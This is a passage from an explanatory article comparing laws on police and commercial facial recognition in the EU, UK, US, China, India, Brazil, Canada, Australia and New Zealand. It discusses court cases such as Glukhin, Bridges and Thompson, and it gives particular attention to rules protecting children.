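Giannini and Tas, however, doubt that searching footage later is less intrusive than identifying people live. Police can draw on much more footage and take as long as they like, so someone who attends a protest may fear for months that they will be identified. They have a good point about protests, because recorded footage of a crowd remains searchable until somebody deletes it, whereas a live camera can find a protester only while it is running.

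EDRi read these rules more strictly in 2024, arguing that police could not search recorded footage until national laws met the Act's conditions, and that the Act already barred anyone but the police from using remote identification. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the text. The Act expressly requires a national law for live police use but says only that countries "may introduce" stricter laws on later searches, and its ban on live use covers only law enforcement.

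The phone app that British officers are testing would also largely fall outside the ban. Under the Act's preamble, police should be able to use information systems to identify someone who refuses to give a name, or cannot prove it, during an identity check. No judge has to approve this. If French law permitted it, an officer in Lyon could therefore do what a British officer did with the 15-year-old who would not say who he was.

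The ban also does not cover a supermarket that scans customers for its own purposes, but the GDPR restricts such scanning. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.5 million for using facial recognition to look for people whom courts had barred from its shops. The system scanned every customer, including children. The AI Act also prohibits anyone, including companies and police, from building a face database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

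### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU postponed many of these rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the ban on live police use in place. But it moved the duties for other "high-risk" systems, which include software for searching recorded footage, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

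Some police forces will have even longer to comply. The rules apply to a system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A force that buys search software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without the 48-hour approval rule. Other EU law still allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, but this is a general standard that someone must enforce, usually after the search.

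The delay also postpones a safeguard against wrongful stops. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this safeguard requires two trained people to separately confirm a match before police act on it. For live use, nobody may rely on the software alone even now, so at least one officer must check the match.

The omnibus also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

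### Hungary and the Pride march

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament used child protection to justify facial recognition of demonstrators. It banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to under-18s, and it let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The obvious target was Budapest's annual Pride march. Police banned the march, but well over 100,000 people are thought to have attended on 28 June, and the police later said they would not fine them.

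Using live facial recognition to identify people at a banned march would clearly violate the AI Act. Attending one is a petty offence, which is not on the Act's list of 16 serious crimes and carries a penalty far below the four-year threshold. But the Act's ban on live recognition does not apply if police photograph the crowd and search for the faces the next day. Rights groups answered that Hungary's system could work fast enough to count as real time, but proving this would require evidence of how police used it.

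The postponed rules should eventually help, because they forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. A government might still argue that a petty offence counts as a crime. Until the rules apply, Hungarians who object to a later search must rely on data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Hungary's experience suggests that requiring a specific law is not enough. The Hungarian parliament passed such a law, but its purpose was wrong, and only a higher law limiting the permitted purposes could stop a majority from choosing that purpose.

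### The cardboard figure in the Moscow underground

The leading European Court of Human Rights case also concerns a protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram and used facial recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him at a station, apparently after detecting him with live facial recognition cameras. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

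Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it or tell him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, since the government did not really deny it and nothing else explained how they had found him so fast. This matters for anyone in a similar position, because a police force could otherwise defeat a claim by keeping no records.

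In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), judges at the European Court of Human Rights held that police use of facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. They strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, because it allowed police to process biometric data for almost any judicial purpose. But they decided the case mainly on its facts. Glukhin had been peaceful and had endangered nobody, so tracking him down with facial recognition was not "necessary in a democratic society".

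In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police need modern techniques and did not rule out facial recognition against serious crime. It would probably accept a search for an abducted child under a clear law. Hungary's plan to identify people at a peaceful march looks very much like what the court condemned. The weakness of this protection is that it is slow. Glukhin waited almost four years for a ruling, and Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by then.

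### Why Ed Bridges won

British courts have applied the same Convention to police facial recognition in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face near shops in December 2017 and at a protest against an arms fair in March 2018. He lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points in August 2020.

The judges found that the force's rules left too much to individual officers on two points, which they called the "who" question and the "where" question. A watchlist could include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, which might mean almost anybody, and no rule properly limited where officers could park the van. An interference with privacy has to be "in accordance with the law", and a rule that leaves these decisions to officers is too vague to meet that requirement.

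The judges also found that the force's data protection assessment was flawed, because it wrongly assumed that the scans complied with privacy rights. The force had also breached its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never properly checked whether the software treated women or ethnic minorities worse. The manufacturer, citing commercial secrecy, would not reveal which faces it had used to train the software. The judges said the police had to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

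Bridges lost his argument about proportionality because the court considered the effect on each passer-by negligible. The judges also did not say that Parliament had to pass an Act. Police could comply by writing better policies, which they did. The government revised its code of practice for surveillance cameras, and in 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance telling forces to set criteria for watchlists and locations.

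### Why Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost

The Metropolitan Police rewrote its facial recognition policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, whom the system had misidentified as his brother, challenged the policy together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Two judges, Holgate and Farbey, heard the case in January 2026 and dismissed it on 21 April.

The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle. They argued that the new policy still let officers use it across much of London, particularly in busy places. According to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the official press summary, the policy permits only three kinds of deployment:

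- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a sought person is likely to be at a particular place

The judges decided that these limits, together with the rules on watchlists and senior approval, were clear enough. The law requires a policy to prevent arbitrary decisions, but not to remove all discretion. The claimants objected that police could choose hotspots partly from "operational experience", which sounded to them like an officer's instinct. The court read the phrase as meaning the whole force's experience, used alongside crime data, and called the system "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer. It also accepted evidence that some quiet areas qualify as hotspots while many crowded ones do not.

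The High Court harshly criticised some of the claimants' evidence. It excluded or ignored much of Carlo's statement because she had written as an advocate, and it refused to admit an academic's reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked. The judges had to decide only whether the policy was clear enough to be lawful, though the cameras' coverage and performance may matter a great deal to the public.

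Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered, including whether it is proportionate to scan thousands of people to find a few and whether the Metropolitan Police have met the equality duty on which Bridges won. The court did not consider the equality duty because the claimants did not raise it, and it did not examine deployments at major events. The force can fairly say that its policy is lawful on the points the judges considered, but Rowley's question about why anyone would choose not to use the technology goes well beyond what they decided. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was expected.

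### The British plan of November 2026

The UK government published the response to its consultation on 4 November 2026. The consultation had received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails. The Home Office did not treat these as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In the response, the Home Office promises a statute on facial recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies.

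A new watchdog would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. It would advise on standards and check whether forces comply. In what the Home Office calls "extreme cases", it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force using the technology. That is a stronger sanction than a critical report, but it would come after something had gone wrong, whereas a judge in the EU can refuse a search before it starts. The Home Office's announcement does not mention independent approval of each deployment, so British police would apparently continue to approve their own.

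The law would also require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Including age is important because the National Physical Laboratory's tests included nobody under 12. If "age" in the statute means only that the software must treat 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds alike, the tests still won't measure how well it identifies a missing six-year-old. The law or its code should state the ages that a test must cover.

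Two codes of practice would supplement the statute, one for the police and one for businesses that use facial recognition against crime, including shops, which now have only general data protection law to follow. It is unclear how strictly the second code would be enforced.

The announcement contains no rule on putting children on watchlists, although Liberty had proposed one and the Children's Commissioner had questioned the practice. It also describes proper use as looking for "wanted people" who could be in the area. Taken literally, that excludes missing people whom the police don't want to arrest, such as a girl who has run away from a care home. EconoTimes reports that the framework would also cover "certain safeguarding work", which would answer Liberty's worry that searches for missing people might have no legal basis. How far this extends depends on what "certain" includes. Finding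 an abducted child surely counts, but a council might also describe tracking teenagers around a housing estate as safeguarding.

On 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the Act itself and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had recently watched deployments and found that practices differed between police forces. The question about safeguards is probably the more important, because a government can usually change a code with much less scrutiny than an Act.

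The plan is to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster made his statement. Until the bill becomes law, police continue to work under the present rules. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to the Metropolitan Police's trial of the phone app on 20 November, about two weeks after the government promised new safeguards.

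The bill would cover England and Wales. Scotland has no specific statute for live facial recognition either. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech* that Webster has also warned about Scotland's position.

### One missing child under both systems

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears on her way home from school. At 4 p.m. a witness tells the police she saw the girl walking towards the main railway station with a stranger. Officers have a good recent photograph of the girl and want to search for her with live cameras.

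| | EU country with a national law | EU country without one | London now | England and Wales under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May police scan for her live? | Yes | No, if the search has a law enforcement purpose | Yes | Probably, as law enforcement or safeguarding |
| Who approves? | A judge or independent authority | Nobody can | A senior police officer | Apparently the police |
| What if they cannot wait? | Start, then apply within 24 hours | The ban still applies | An officer can approve it quickly | Not yet known |
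| Who else can be on the watchlist? | Only people whose search the judge approves | Nobody | Anyone who fits the force's policy | Not yet known |

In Frankfurt, officers could ask a judge that afternoon for permission to use facial recognition to find the girl, or start at once if they could not possibly reach one. They would have to limit the search to the places where she might be and to the time they needed. If they had a picture of the stranger and suspected him of kidnapping, they could search for him too only if the law of Hesse allowed it, since a state may adopt some of the AI Act's exceptions and leave out others. Once they found the girl, they would have to switch the system off because its purpose had ended.

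Police in an EU country without such a law could send officers to the station with her photograph to search the recorded footage. They might learn that she had boarded a train at 4.20, which would be valuable but possibly an hour too late to stop the man on the platform. This possible delay is the strongest objection to leaving the exceptions unused, and a legislature that leaves them unused should do so by an open decision rather than through inaction.

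In London the search would fit the third kind of deployment, since the witness has given the police specific intelligence about a place. The College of Policing would want officers to take legal and technical advice first because the girl is under 13. They could add her to the force's ordinary watchlist and look for thousands of other people at the same time. That would probably lead to some useful arrests, but it would also give officers more false alerts to check while they looked for her.

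Getting the judge's approval would take the Frankfurt police little time in a real emergency, and it would prevent them from using the search for the girl as a reason to search for everybody else. Britain could adopt that rule without adopting the whole ban. But legal permission does not ensure that police will add a missing child to a watchlist. No statute forbade British Transport Police to look for a nine-year-old at London stations, but they left all under-13s off their watchlists because they did not get legal advice in time. An Act that listed finding missing children as a permitted purpose, and set out the conditions, would have settled much of the legal question in advance.

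## The law in the United States, India, China and other countries

If a child disappeared in Seattle, Washington State law would let the police search for the child with live facial recognition after getting a court order solely for that purpose, or immediately in an emergency. Police in an American city with a full ban could not use it at all. In most of the United States, as in India and China, police would not need a judge's approval.

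The countries can be compared by whether police may scan faces in public, whether private bodies may do so, whether children have separate rules, and who enforces the limits. US law takes the longest to explain because it varies by state and city.

### No general federal law in the United States

The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024 that no federal law specifically governed police use of facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*. The service's May 2026 report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, describes several bills, including one that would require police forces to have their software tested every year for accuracy and bias. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have hardly begun to decide whether scanning a face in the street counts as a search.

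No general federal law governs companies' use of facial recognition either. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, as it did against Rite Aid, but only one company at a time. By August 2025, 23 states had passed or expanded laws against the mass scraping of biometric data, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025).

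### State and city limits on the police

Fifteen US states had limited police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025). In Oregon and New Hampshire, the only limit is a ban on using the software with police body cameras. Seven states forbid arrests based solely on a match, six limit searches to serious crimes, and four require a warrant, probable cause or a court order. Vermont banned almost all police use in 2020 and added an exception a year later for investigating the sexual exploitation of children.

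Laperruque thinks every state should require a warrant, because police mostly search for the face of someone pictured committing a crime, and the picture gives a judge good reason to approve. This argument is persuasive for stored images but does not work for live cameras, since no judge could find good reason to suspect a whole crowd.

A few states have rules for live facial recognition. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for continuous surveillance or real-time identification, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington also has a separate court order for missing people, which is the closest American equivalent to the European Union's exception. Montana prohibits "continuous" facial recognition, according to National Law Review's *Montana Passes Law Regulating Facial Recognition Use by Police*, and its warrant rule has exceptions for emergencies and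 for identifying missing people. Montana police could probably use facial recognition on a photograph of a lost boy who cannot say who he is, but they probably could not run it on live cameras in a station to look for him.

Pupils' protection also depends on where they live. Utah's warrant rule does not apply at public schools, airports or courthouses. New York's ban keeps facial recognition out of public schools, and so does Maine's law, according to the ACLU of Maine.

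More than twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Austin and Pittsburgh, have banned police use of facial recognition altogether, according to the ACLU of Maryland. But the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them. California's ban on using the software with body cameras expired in January 2023, and the state had not replaced it two years later.

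### Live alerts in New Orleans

By January 2025, police in New Orleans had been receiving live facial recognition alerts for about two years, but Laperruque wrote that month that nobody had documented American police scanning crowds.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let officers request it when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine (2022). The ordinance required regular reports and did not allow police to use the technology as a "surveillance tool". Project NOLA, a non-profit camera network founded by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, used more than 200 of its cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist and sent matches to officers' phones. At least 34 arrests followed, none of which the police reported to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation*.

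The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that she then asked the council to allow them. Ten inmates had escaped from the city's jail in May, and Project NOLA had tracked one of them by his face. The escape was a reasonable example to choose, because the police knew whom they were looking for and why.

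The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers search for missing people with a lieutenant's written approval, or without it if someone was in imminent danger. One paragraph allows searches for any suspect with an arrest warrant, but another limits these searches to warrants for listed crimes. The councillor who proposed a new ordinance withdrew it in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

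The old limits therefore remained in force, but some officers ignored them. Emails show they were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so his system could locate suspects, according to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. Stanley concedes that he has no proof of later use. When the researcher who obtained the emails complained, the police replied that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Under that interpretation, the police could avoid almost any limit by having somebody else run the software.

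The researcher Matthew Wollenweber says Project NOLA's staff added people to the watchlist after finding them among a suspected gang member's social media contacts. A teenager could be added because of a friend, and she could not use public records law to find out because it does not cover the network.

### Illinois gives people a right to sue

Illinois has the strongest American rule on private use of biometric data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017), enacted in 2008, requires a private body to tell people in writing, before collecting their biometric data, that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also first obtain a "written release" from the person or from a legally authorised representative, for example if the person is a child. A shop that scans everyone at the door could hardly comply, because it would need each customer's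 signature before scanning them.

People can sue without waiting for a regulator. In 2014 a 14-year-old boy on a school trip gave his thumbprint to the Six Flags amusement park for a season pass, and his mother sued because nobody had asked for her written consent. The company argued that he had suffered no harm, but in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the breach of his rights was enough to sue. Six Flags later settled with its visitors for $36 million.

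In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could have claimed $500,000, at $1,000 per scan. The legislature changed the law in August 2024 to allow one recovery per person. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains that the worker can now recover $1,000 if the employer was negligent, or up to $5,000 if it acted intentionally. This is a fairer measure of what one person has lost, and a company that scans a million people without consent still risks at least $1 billion.

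The current text from the Illinois General Assembly excludes state and local government agencies from the act's definition of a private entity, so the act does not cover the police. A bill to bar the state's police from using biometric identification was in committee, according to PolicyRisk's *Biometric Surveillance Act*.

Other states rely on public enforcement. Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric law, but Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion to settle one such case. Connecticut's 2026 law lets businesses use facial recognition for security without asking each customer. They must post signs at their entrances and compare faces only with a database that they alone maintain, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. The database rule appears to stop businesses from pooling their watchlists, so one chain's false accusation against a teenager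 should not cause another chain to flag them.

### What the federal children's rules reach

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial websites and apps to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to those whose operators know a user is a child. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission added biometric identifiers, including facial templates, voiceprints and walking patterns, to the personal information covered by its COPPA rule. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. A company whose game computes a template of a nine-year-old's face now needs a parent's consent and may not keep the template indefinitely.

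The rule gives her no protection in the street. It does not bind the police and generally does not cover non-profit groups like Project NOLA. A shop's security camera is not an online service directed at children, even if the shop sells toys. The protection also ends on her 13th birthday. Her parents cannot sue, because only the Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the rule.

The rule also applies only partly to schools, because the Commission has long accepted a school's consent in place of a parent's when a company uses pupils' data only for the school's purposes. A separate federal law treats a pupil's biometric record as personal information, which schools generally may not disclose without consent, but the law does not stop schools from collecting such records.

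### China restricts companies more than the police

China's rules on private use are stricter than those of most American states. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025. The Measures require anyone who uses facial recognition to have a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", and to choose the method that affects people least. If another way of checking identity would work as well, the operator must offer it. The data must normally stay on the device that collected it. An operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details with the authorities within 30 working days.

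In public places, an operator may install facial recognition only if it is necessary to maintain public security, and must put up clear signs. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's analysis *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology*, walking into a camera's range does not necessarily count as consent, but looking directly at a device or using a labelled lane might.

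If an operator relies on consent, a parent or guardian must give it for a child under 14. An operator that justifies a camera on public security grounds does not need parental consent, but it must still write special rules for storing, using and sharing the child's data.

The Measures expressly exempt only research and the training of algorithms, not the police. The police have little need for an exemption, because the ministry that runs them approved the Measures and helps to enforce them, and "public security" is the purpose for which the Measures allow cameras. China's general privacy law also lets state bodies process the data their duties require, and they need not tell people when that would hinder their work.

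In practice, the necessity test does little to restrain the Chinese government. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used facial recognition software 500,000 times in one month to check whether passers-by were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Regulations in force since April 2025 require operators of public security cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days and give it to the police for purposes such as criminal investigations. London's police, by contrast, must delete their footage within 31 days.

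People in China have won cases against companies over facial data. In 2020 a Hangzhou court ordered a safari park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a legal scholar who had objected when the park began requiring face scans at the gate. No comparable ruling against the police is well known. A parent could use the 2025 rules to challenge a shop or a private school, but would have little chance of getting a child's face removed from a police system.

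### India's long list of exceptions

India has no statute on police use of facial recognition. In 2017 its Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, and that the state may interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. Opponents argue that police facial recognition fails the first test.

The Delhi police relied instead on a High Court order about missing children. Judges in that litigation later complained that the software had solved no cases. In December 2019 the force used the software to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In March 2020 the home minister told Parliament that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people involved in riots in Delhi, with the help of pictures from voter cards and driving licences. An order about finding missing children is very weak authority for identifying rioters,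 even if that may be a good use of police time.

S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, brought the best-known court challenge. In May 2021 police officers stopped him in the street, told him to take off his pandemic mask and photographed him. He asked the Telangana High Court to rule that facial recognition without a specific law is unconstitutional. In January 2022 the court told the state to respond, and three years later it had not decided the case.

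Most duties in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, including those on consent and children, do not apply to data processed to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute any offence. Police who use this exemption must still keep the data secure. Searches for missing children probably qualify, because the Supreme Court told police in 2013 to presume that a missing child is a victim of kidnapping or trafficking. The central government can also exempt any government body from the entire Act on grounds such as security and public order.

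The act treats everyone under 18 as a child. It requires private bodies to obtain a parent's verifiable consent and forbids them to track children or monitor their behaviour, with penalties of up to two billion rupees. But the rules of November 2025 exempt schools that track pupils for educational activities or safety. Schools in Karnataka already take attendance by facial recognition, and a school could argue that the exemption lets it do this without parental consent.

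The main duties in India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act apply only from May 2027. Until then, companies must follow rules from 2011, which require written consent for biometric data. A Data Protection Board will enforce the new act, but the government appoints its members, which weakens the board's independence in cases about the government's own cameras.

### Brazil, from the metro to the stadium

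Brazil's general data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive but does not apply to public security or criminal investigation. It leaves those to a separate law, which had not been passed when São Paulo built its Smart Sampa network. In December 2024 the Senate approved a bill on artificial intelligence that would restrict live recognition in public. Its exceptions include searches for missing people and for anyone wanted on an arrest warrant, so most of what Smart Sampa does could probably continue.

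Private use has met more resistance. In 2021, a São Paulo court fined a metro operator for using cameras in advertising screens to estimate passengers' age, sex and mood without their consent. An appeal court later raised the fine to 500,000 reais.

A 2023 statute in Brazil requires football stadiums that hold more than 20,000 people to identify spectators biometrically at the entrance. Data protection law requires anyone who handles a child's data to act in the child's best interests, which is hard to reconcile with making a face scan a condition of watching a match. In 2025 the data protection authority began examining 23 clubs, partly over their handling of children's data.

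### Canada and Quebec

Canada has no federal statute on facial recognition. Its Privacy Commissioner found in 2021 that the national police had broken general privacy law by searching a database of billions of pictures that the company Clearview AI had taken from the internet. The commissioner cannot fine the police or a company. In December 2025 police in Edmonton began testing body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people, while the provincial privacy commissioner was still reviewing the plan.

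Quebec is stricter with businesses. They must notify its regulator at least 60 days before they start using a biometric database, and a parent must consent for a child under 14. In February 2025 the regulator told the supermarket chain Metro that it could not use facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without shoppers' express consent. Because thieves would refuse, the decision in effect stopped the plan before Metro had scanned any customers, a stage at which few regulators elsewhere get the chance to intervene.

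### Australia and New Zealand

Australian privacy law requires consent for biometric data, with exceptions, one of which gave Bunnings a partial defence. It has no special rule for children's faces in public places. A children's privacy code, which the regulator must register by 10 December 2026, covers online services. The police also work under general law, although a 2023 act forbids nearly all use of the government's identity-matching services to search for an unknown face. Since June 2025 people have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but usually not over police work.

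New Zealand has a code specifically for biometrics, which took effect in November 2025. Organisations that already used the technology had until 3 August 2026 to comply. Organisations must show that the benefit is proportionate to the loss of privacy, tell people about the system and use safeguards. The code also forbids most attempts to infer emotions from biometric data.

The code followed a trial of live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets, which scanned faces about 226 million times in 2024, counting repeat visits. The Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with the law, partly because the shops quickly deleted nearly all the scans and left under-18s off their watchlists. The system still scanned every child who came in with a parent, but it could not flag a 15-year-old known for shoplifting. Liberty wants a less absolute rule on including children in British police watchlists.

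New Zealand's police have a policy against using live facial recognition, but they could change it themselves. In 2021 the privacy commissioner, who is independent of the police, ordered them to stop unlawfully photographing people, after complaints that officers were taking pictures of young Māori in the street. The government has since proposed a law that would give officers wider powers to record people in public.

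### The rules side by side

| Country | May police scan faces in public? | May private bodies? | Rule for children | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, unless state or city law limits it | Usually; Illinois requires written consent | Parental consent online under 13; school bans in some states | Courts, attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission |
| China | Yes, for public security | In public places, only if necessary for public security | Guardian's consent under 14, if consent is the basis | Internet regulator and police |
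| India | Yes, in practice; no specific law | With consent or another legal ground | Parental consent under 18 from May 2027; exemption for schools | Data Protection Board |
| Brazil | Yes, in practice; outside the general data law | Under rules for sensitive data; large stadiums must | Child's best interests | Data protection authority and courts |
| Canada | No specific law | Generally with consent | Parental consent under 14 in Quebec | Federal and provincial commissioners |
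| Australia | No specific law | With consent, or under exceptions for threats and crime | None specific to cameras | Privacy Commissioner and courts |
| New Zealand | Police policy is against live use | Yes, if proportionate | No fixed age for cameras | Privacy Commissioner |

### Which limits have teeth

Courts and regulators have enforced limits on companies far more often than on the police. Six Flags and Meta paid to settle lawsuits, the São Paulo metro operator was fined, and the grocery chain Metro never started its plan in Quebec. Illinois's act works particularly well because a family can sue without persuading an official that the case matters.

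Limits on the police have mostly held where someone outside the force could give it orders, as in New Zealand and Detroit. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error, and he sued. Under a 2024 settlement, when the software matches someone, officers need other evidence before they put that person in a photo line-up.

Several other limits have little effect in practice. India's rules for children do not yet apply, and China's necessity test has no visible effect on the police. New Orleans had a clear ordinance that required reporting, but the police left the live alerts out of their reports, and the public learned of them from a newspaper.

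In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must reveal any use of facial recognition in an investigation, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*. This may help defendants, whose lawyers can then challenge a bad match or an illegal search, but it doesn't help people who are never prosecuted. If officers stop a 14-year-old because of a false match and let her go ten minutes later, she may never learn why they stopped her.
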